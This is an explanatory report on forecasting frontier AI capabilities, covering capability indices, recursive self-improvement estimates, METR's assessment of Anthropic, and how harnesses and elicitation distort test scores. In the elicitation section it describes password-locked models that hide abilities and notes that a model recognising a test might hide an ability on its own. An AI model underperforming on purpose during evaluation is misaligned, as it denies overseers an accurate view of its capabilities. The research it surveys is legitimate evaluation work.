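Outsiders also often don't know how much compute a model used. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a fivefold range. Even with an exact figure, a forecast would have to account for improving training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though estimates from their three sets of models range from no improvement to fiftyfold. On their central estimate, better methods would raise capability by about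 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. That is more than half of the frontier's total gain, so a forecast from compute alone could miss half of it.

### Filling in a missing result

Some measurements take weeks, and by then a model's scores on other tests are public, so a forecaster can use those scores to estimate the missing one. Ho and colleagues tried this with METR's time horizon. They fitted a line relating capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The combined capability score explained 85% of the variation in horizons. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%, and two, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average.

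In February 2026, one forecaster used a similar method to estimate the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR published its measurements. The method drew on ten benchmarks and eight models with known horizons. In a poll, the forecaster's online followers guessed an average of 8.7 hours for Codex and 7.9 hours for Opus. The forecaster's estimate for Codex was close to the poll average, but the estimate for Opus was far higher, mainly because Opus scored exceptionally well on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles.

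The forecaster suspected that Anthropic had published the scores that made Opus look best, and guessed 8.7 hours instead. Two weeks later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of benchmark results. Adding them changed the estimated difficulty of several benchmarks, and the new calculation put Codex slightly ahead of Opus, reversing their earlier order.

METR now estimates about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the forecaster's guess of 8.7 hours was about a quarter too low and the poll was about a third too low. A smaller adjustment would have made the guess more accurate. But because of a quirk in how METR fits its estimate, the figure would have fallen to nine hours if Opus 4.6 had passed all the shortest tasks. That change is almost as large as the forecaster's error.

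A cruder rule, that five ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon, does about as well. In the September data, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 150 and Opus 4.6 scores 155, so by this rule the horizon would double from 293 minutes to 586, just under ten hours. This uses scores that Epoch estimated months later, so it isn't a true forecast, but it suggests that elaborate calculations add little when the measurement is this noisy.

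### Asking people and AI models

Another approach is to describe the test to a knowledgeable forecaster and ask for a predicted score. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave AI models written descriptions of benchmarks, with the names and results removed, and asked them to predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. The descriptions covered the task, the scoring rule and how researchers had prompted the tested model. GPT-5 was the best forecaster, with an average error of about 15 points on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the overall average every time.

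In a small comparison, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description. Their average error was 19.6 points, only about two points better than guessing the average, and GPT-5 did better on the same questions. Park and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more reliable at ordering two subsets of a benchmark by difficulty, especially when the real gap between them was large. That could help a researcher decide which test to build, but it is not much use for predicting the gain at a launch, because an error of 15 points is larger than many of the gains developers announce.

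AI models also seem to be poor at predicting scientific advances in general. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on questions built from 4,760 published advances in eight disciplines. The models chose among four possible technical approaches, and predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date and when results would appear.

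GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. No model scored above 53% when predicting whether an advance would happen, which is barely better than a coin toss. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%, but that comparison may be unfair because Wu and colleagues corrected the models' scores for any general tendency to say yes or no.

These scores may not measure foresight. GPT-5.4 was also right only about 50% of the time on advances from before its training data ended, so the questions may be very hard to answer even with hindsight. Many of the false statements were slightly altered versions of true ones.

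All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months. Part of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose a forecaster expects ten advances in 2027 and two of them arrive early, in 2025. A test built only from published advances would include those two and leave out the other eight, so the forecaster would look too pessimistic. The models may well be too cautious, but the average error exaggerates how cautious they are.

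The results are better when a model can see the beginning of what it is predicting. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected records of 682 real training runs. They showed forecasters the first 20% of each run, with its settings, a description and some of its code, and asked for the rest of the curve. They compared 11 language models with statistical methods, using the score

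skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / error from repeating the last observed value)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that does no better than assuming no change scores 0. Zhao and colleagues took the geometric mean of the error ratios across runs so that one unusual run would not dominate.

On smooth loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, which means its error was about a third of the no-change forecast's. The best statistical curve-fitter, which had no information about the experiment, scored 0.62. The language models had a bigger advantage on reinforcement learning rewards, which fluctuate much more. The best language model scored 0.43 on these, and the best curve-fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of the strongest model's advantage came from the experiment's description and code.

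Zhao and colleagues also found that adding records of related runs to the prompt reduced errors on loss curves by 39%. In a separate experiment, they trained models with different code changes that took effect only after the visible part of the run, so the early curves gave no sign of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs from a description of the changes. Choosing whichever run was ahead in the visible part was right in only 46% of cases.

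Two weaknesses matter for predicting a new system. First, no method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail. Second, when the researchers applied the same approach to AI agents doing research projects, no forecast for a single agent's run was more accurate than assuming it would stay at its last value. The forecasters could only rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come, and they needed several runs of each task to do so.

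Long before release, a developer could use such forecasts to decide which training runs to continue. Outsiders rarely see a frontier model's training records. Even the developer would be forecasting only a loss or a reward, so it would still have to work out what the finished model could do.

### Why a single ability can appear suddenly

The index is easier to predict than individual benchmark scores, partly because it combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. In the ECI's formula, a benchmark's score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/a capability points, where a is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 0.2, that rise takes 22 points, or about 19 months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. With a slope of 1, it takes less than four months, so a single new model could account for most of it. Because the benchmarks rise at different times, their combined movement is smooth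 even if each one rises abruptly.

Benchmarks on which scores rise abruptly are especially hard to forecast before the rise begins. If every model scores close to zero, forecasters can tell that the benchmark is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect models to succeed later than they actually do.

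Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such sudden gains are real. Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which were absent in small language models and appeared in larger ones, often after scores had long stayed no better than chance. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring, since a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make steady improvement look sudden.

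Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Gradual progress on single steps would therefore look like a leap to a researcher who measured only completed tasks.

This is a good reason to measure progress in smaller pieces, which gives forecasters something to extrapolate from. The leap still matters, because someone who wants a working program, or is worried about a working cyberattack, cares whether the whole task succeeds. Predicting that requires a very accurate forecast of the success rate per step. On a task with 100 steps, raising that rate from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing the task from 37% to 90%. Scoring also may not explain every sudden gain, since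 a model can learn a new internal method fairly quickly during training.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied a case of this in very small models. The ability was "induction", or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if a passage has mentioned "Ms Okafor", a model with this ability can predict "Okafor" the next time it reads "Ms". Researchers already knew that a part of the network that tracks the previous word tends to form first. Howe tested whether its appearance could predict when induction would follow.

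He trained 30 models with the same settings but different random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and the order in which models developed it matched the order in which they developed induction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977). The training loss gave nearly the same order, but only about 50 steps before induction appeared, when the change was already under way.

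Howe then held the forecasting rule fixed and tested it on new models. The rule predicted a 300-step window in which induction would appear, and it was right for all ten models with a wider network and nine of the ten trained on a different artificial language. These are good results, but the problem was easier than it may sound. All the models in the first group developed induction within 1,750 steps of one another, so predicting the same step for every model would never have been far off.

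The rule also failed a test that Howe designed to produce false alarms. He created a language in which keeping track of the previous word was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The precursor appeared in all ten, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave none. The fixed gap of 975 steps did not hold when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap. Across 80 runs, Howe found that the precursor appeared about 84% of the way to induction, and a rule based on that fraction passed another test on five new models.

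The evidence so far comes from a single author, Howe, who studied tiny models and one well-understood ability. He limits his claim to abilities whose precursors researchers already know. Before using the method on a frontier model, a developer would have to choose an ability to look for, find out what forms before it, and check for false alarms by training comparable models that cannot develop it. Developers cannot take these steps for an ability nobody has thought of.

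## Does each new system speed up the making of the next?

Extending a trend line works only while the pace of progress stays roughly constant. The main reason to expect that pace to change is that developers now use AI systems in the research that produces new ones. If a better system makes research faster, the next system arrives sooner and makes research faster again. Progress could then accelerate without any growth in staff or hardware.

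### Good's argument and the number it depends on

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at any intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people could, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback can run through a whole research operation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, and doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code.

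"Unquestionably" was too strong, because although a better machine does more research, the next improvement may also be harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, or if research runs short of some other input.

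Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled this race between capacity and difficulty in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Their model tracks software efficiency, which is roughly the amount of AI work a developer can get from a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research. The key number, r, is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

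Suppose that AI does all the research, compute is no constraint, and r is 1.2. To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers now get through twice as much work per month. The new doubling therefore takes 1.78/2, or 0.89, of the time the last one took. In general,

time for one doubling / time for the doubling before = 2^(1/r − 1)

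| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | about 12 years |

In the bottom row, progress still slows down even though AI does all the research and every improvement helps with the next, so full automation is not enough for an explosion.

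Even if r is 1.2, progress accelerates slowly at first, because efficiency has to rise 64-fold before the doubling time halves. Taken literally, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about nine times the length of the first, which is impossible for real software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that runs one calculation on a chip. If a kernel is already 50% efficient, programmers can at most double its speed. As software approached such limits, r would have to fall.

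### How limited compute weakens the loop

The formula also assumes that people are no longer a bottleneck. If people still did a fifth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than five times as fast, however good the AI became.

The assumption about compute probably matters more. AI researchers might produce many promising ideas quickly, but they have to train models to find out which ones work. Suppose that labour and experiments contribute equally to research, so that doubling the AI labour on a fixed stock of chips raises output by only 41% (a factor of the square root of two). At an r of 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.78/1.41, or 1.26, times as long as the one before. Progress would therefore slow down, and would accelerate only if r exceeded 2.

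It is unclear how close this is to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was used for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training. This shows that experiments use a lot of compute, but AI researchers might learn to design ones that need less. The one attempt they cite to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. There is also evidence that better training methods have helped mostly in very large training runs. If so, some of their value depends on compute continuing to grow.

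In practice, compute keeps growing. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This second, economic loop could accelerate progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. It also makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a company whose models are improving faster is usually also spending more.

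### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR carried out the closest outside examination of this question at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 key employees and saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, and records of Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the published findings at length.

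The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

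The estimate draws on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. According to thezvi, Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest of these models, was about 1.7.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* gives AI's share as "perhaps 80%", which is the researchers' subjective estimate, and they disagreed about it.

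These figures imply that AI alone has less than doubled the pace of progress. If the overall pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That fits Anthropic's statements fairly well. In its August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. However, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the new findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

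Employees' estimates are far higher. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR gives it little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents, but that the company said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Code is only one input to a new model, and more of it isn't always better.

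Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

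METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, according to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anyone with the scores could recalculate the 1.9 slope, but the 80% is a judgement, and most of the grounds for it are not public.

### Could spending and catching up explain it?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute. Other inputs can also grow, as when a company hires more researchers, runs more experiments or buys more training data.

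Naam's other explanation is that Anthropic was behind and caught up, and the public ECI gives this some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, a rise of 14 points a year. The rate from Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was about 23 points a year, or about 18 if measured to Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's released models have improved 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast since Opus 4.5 as they did before it, depending on which end point is used.

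Epoch AI found that the frontier kept rising at about 14 points a year over the same period. Opus 4.5 came out three or four points behind the leading model, and by June Anthropic was in front. Closing that gap in under seven months adds roughly six or seven points a year to a company's rate, which is most of the difference between 14 and 23. Catching up is presumably easier than leading, since some of the methods are already known to work. But AI could have helped Anthropic catch up, and public scores can't show what its unreleased models have done since.

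OpenAI's released models show no clear sign of a similar jump. They gained 16 ECI points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 a year. OpenAI also keeps its own index, but thezvi thought the version in the GPT-6.2 system card had too few data points to show whether the new models were on trend or above it.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people still seem to supply most of the important ideas. In September, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how it uses agents in its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that by August agents were doing more of the coding, experiments and troubleshooting, but rarely did high-level planning. Naam adds that agents at OpenAI were still reliable only on short tasks. McCandlish described a similar situation at Anthropic, saying METR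 had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

This limits how far AI has closed Good's loop, but it doesn't rule out a large speed-up. A researcher who tests an idea in a week instead of a month gets results much sooner, even if the idea was entirely human. Writing in May 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress much. METR's findings are a reason to revise that view for Anthropic, and a weaker reason to revise it for the industry.

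### A speed-up that sustains itself

AI could double the pace of research once and leave it there. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each new model has to add enough to research to bring about a larger gain in the next. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

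Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, which is close to Eth and Davidson's r, at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from the relation between training compute and ECI scores, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The middle number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one ECI point higher must make research at least about 15% more productive.

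They compare this with Anthropic's experience between February 2025 and spring 2026, when its models gained about 16 points. At 15% a point, research productivity would have grown more than ninefold. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is probably too high. Even that gain works out at only 9% a point. On these figures the loop was not self-sustaining, though Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been increasing.

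The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, for example, estimates that efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9%. The inputs could just as easily be wrong in the other direction. Coding agents have probably made research effort grow faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold, and an engineer's productivity isn't the same as a company's research output.

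The newer staff reports show that the answer could change quickly. The 12-fold figure was double what Anthropic's staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research output really doubled between those two models, the increase would pass the 15% test as long as the newer model was less than about five points ahead. The reports are too unreliable to establish that output doubled, but a strengthening loop would produce results like these.

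A self-sustaining loop could still improve only the abilities that are easy to test automatically, such as finding better training algorithms. According to AP, METR similarly cautions that its own estimate might not extend beyond tasks that a program or language model can grade.

### What OpenAI's "High" rating asserts

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first publicly released OpenAI model to get that rating in this category, while GPT-6.2 Sol fell short. Despite the category's name, a "High" rating requires much less than the ability of a model to improve itself.

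In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model counted as "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, "Critical", required fully automated AI research. A model could reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or if it helped to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted several months.

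thezvi describes the five tests that OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. The model had to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster kernels for an OpenAI chip, cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already-trained model on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. All of these are useful parts of AI research, with results that are fairly easy to check. None of them tests whether the model can choose a research direction, and none measures whether OpenAI's next model arrived sooner. A "High" rating is therefore evidence that a model can help with research. How much it speeds up the research is a separate question, and METR needed eleven weeks and confidential records to attempt an answer at Anthropic.

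### The schedule in AI 2027

The best-known forecast based on this feedback is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes a fictional company whose successive AI systems each speed up algorithmic progress beyond the pace its researchers would achieve without AI.

| System in the scenario | Date | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
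| Agent-1 | early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| Agent-1, updated | late 2026 | 2 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times |

thezvi thinks METR's finding puts Anthropic several months ahead of this timeline. The two figures measure different things, though, because METR's covers all progress in capability, including the part due to more training compute. Suppose that algorithms had supplied just over half of Anthropic's earlier progress, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the frontier, and that compute's contribution stayed the same. If the overall pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have roughly doubled the speed of algorithmic progress. That is about on schedule. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace would give anything from 1.4 to 2.7.

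Other comparisons are less favourable to the scenario. In February 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. If progress ran at that pace from the scenario's start, Agent-4 would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of September 2027. But the grading covered a period before most of the acceleration METR measured. Naam points out that in the scenario, AI would by now be completing software tasks that take people months, which is far beyond what agents do reliably in real research.

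Being on schedule in late 2026 would be little evidence about 2027, because nearly all of the scenario's acceleration comes after Agent-3 and depends on the feedback continuing to strengthen. In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

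### Telling a speed-up from more spending

To show that AI speeds up research, a company would have to make more progress with the same inputs. If it triples its research budget and gets its next model sooner, the larger budget could be the reason. Suppose that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year, and efficiency then starts to grow ninefold a year, which means twice as many doublings per year. If inputs still only triple, research has become more productive, but if they also grow ninefold, the extra inputs are enough to explain the change.

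Measures of research productivity must count the computing power used to run AI systems that do research as an input. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting only staff and experiments would make the effect of that added compute look like a gain in productivity.

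*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that companies track researcher headcount, how they divide compute among uses, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, and how researchers spend their time. It suggests that companies could report the sensitive figures to governments in confidence. With several years of such data, outsiders could make a reasonable estimate of how much of an acceleration the inputs explain.

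The remainder could still come from better human ideas or from copying a rival's methods. To isolate AI's part, a developer could give randomly chosen research teams its newest model and the other teams the previous one, with the same staff and compute budgets, and compare how much each group improved training efficiency over several months. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the gain per ECI point was rising towards the 15% threshold. The drawback is that half of the teams would have to work for months without the company's best model.

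## Why can early test results misstate what a new system can do?

Rankings, forecasts and estimates of acceleration all rely on test scores, which can be badly wrong in a model's first weeks. Some scores are too low because the tester ran the model under poor conditions or didn't find the best way to use it. Others are too high because someone picked the best of several results or because the model had already seen the questions. The errors range from a point or two to most of the scale.

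### How the harness changed scores on ARC-AGI-3

The best-documented case involves the harness for ARC-AGI-3. Each task in this benchmark is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on these games in July 2026. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI attributed the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had to interpret the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

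Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises the early part of a long session instead of dropping it. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

In September, the foundation that runs the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on unpublished games. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

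| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two commonly quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. Astra's score depended heavily on effort under the Standard harness but barely under the adapter, where Astra with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort under the Standard harness. The adapter run was also cheaper at every setting, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort, compared with $26,000 under the Standard harness.

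ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so differences between scores don't come from each company's own software. It also believes that an AI able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person should manage the games under these conditions. OpenAI defends the adapter score by arguing that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way, so deleting the reasoning tests a condition that users of ChatGPT and Codex never encounter. The adapter score is probably the better guide for someone who plans to use Astra in those products.

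It is harder to say which harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because the same interface can handicap some models more than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features available for Claude. Live Science reported the opposite complaint, that the adapter is proprietary and rivals can't use it. But ARC Prize documents both methods in an open repository and now plans to publish both scores.

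ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

Comparing scores from different harnesses was much more misleading than using either harness alone. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done this. Under the Standard harness, the gain from Sol to Astra was 55 points. With memory kept, it was about 60 points, from OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol to Astra's 98.6% at maximum effort. The second comparison is rough because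 OpenAI's figure comes from the public games, on which Sol did better. Either way, the mixed comparison exaggerates the gain by more than 30 points.

A reader could easily repeat the mistake with ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model family without naming the harness. It puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95% and GPT-6.2's 100%.

An older model may also have been much better at these games than its official score suggested. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5, a July model with an official score of 30.16%, scored 99.95%. Strands Agents makes the harness it used, so an independent run on the unpublished games would be far better evidence. If the claim holds up, part of September's apparent leap came from how people ran the models.

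### Ability that testers fail to find

Getting a model to perform as well as it can, known as elicitation, usually takes more than changing two settings. Testers may need to rewrite the instructions, add tools, build a better harness or train the model further. How much capability they miss by stopping early depends on the task, and point gains on different benchmarks aren't comparable.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors proposed a common unit for these gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the model's training compute to get the same improvement without it. Suppose a score rises 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and giving the model a web browser adds 7 points. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(7/10),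 or about 5.

Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Further training to add such a skill typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If that estimate is right, a fivefold gain equals almost eleven months of that progress.

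These factors come from previously published results, and each applies only to particular tasks. A browser could help a lot with factual questions but not at all with arithmetic. Testers also cannot multiply the gains from several enhancements to estimate their combined effect, since two of them may fix the same weakness.

METR ran an early experiment on how much capability testers miss, using versions of GPT-4 from 2023. It gave agents 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website and answering research questions. With the same simple harness, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before any post-training and on 30% in the version OpenAI released in June 2023. That gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

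METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work by giving the agent better tools and instructions, and by training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one when running the same model, so a tester can also easily lower a score by accident.

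The experiment suggests that testers will miss much less of what a model can do if they get a competently trained version rather than a raw one. But METR had spent only a day or two adapting the harness to the raw model, which may have made OpenAI's contribution look too large. METR could also train the released model only in limited ways, so its own contribution could have been larger with full access.

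An experiment like this can't show how much ability remains hidden, because nobody knows the model's true limit. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by training models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. They knew what each model could do with the password, so they could measure how much of that performance each technique recovered without it.

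On multiple-choice questions, better prompting recovered the hidden ability. Steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On a coding task, the researchers used a stronger way of hiding the ability, and only further training recovered it. An outsider who can only send prompts could therefore miss an ability that someone able to train the model would find. It is less clear how often this happens with ordinary models, because an ability that researchers have deliberately locked away may be harder to recover than one that nobody has thought to ask for. (A model that recognises a test might also hide an ability on its own.)

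Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the ability that is easy to bring out. Developers now train models to use tools on long tasks, which covers much of what testers used to add by hand. METR's results fit this view.

ARC-AGI-3 may not be the counterexample it appears to be. OpenAI got Sol's threefold gain by restoring the memory the model had during training, not by finding a new technique. It seems plausible that reinforcement learning leaves less for a careful tester to discover, but makes a model's score fall further when test conditions differ from those in training.

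### Gains that arrive without a new model

Even a thorough test at release can go out of date, because a system can improve while its model stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and argue that they weaken any safety policy that relies mainly on tests before release.

Inference gains come from using more computation on each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen model with four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, when it used a method for combining many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which was generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters because a developer may restrict access to its best model while anyone can download a slightly weaker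 one and run it for longer.

A model can do more when people build a system around it, using tools, instructions and teams of agents. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code for a spying campaign. Once someone works out how to build such a system, others can copy it easily.

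Asset gains come from resources that the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data, government expertise or special equipment. People without access to these resources can't measure the gains well. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson's finding that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute, but this doesn't show that classified government data would have a similar effect.

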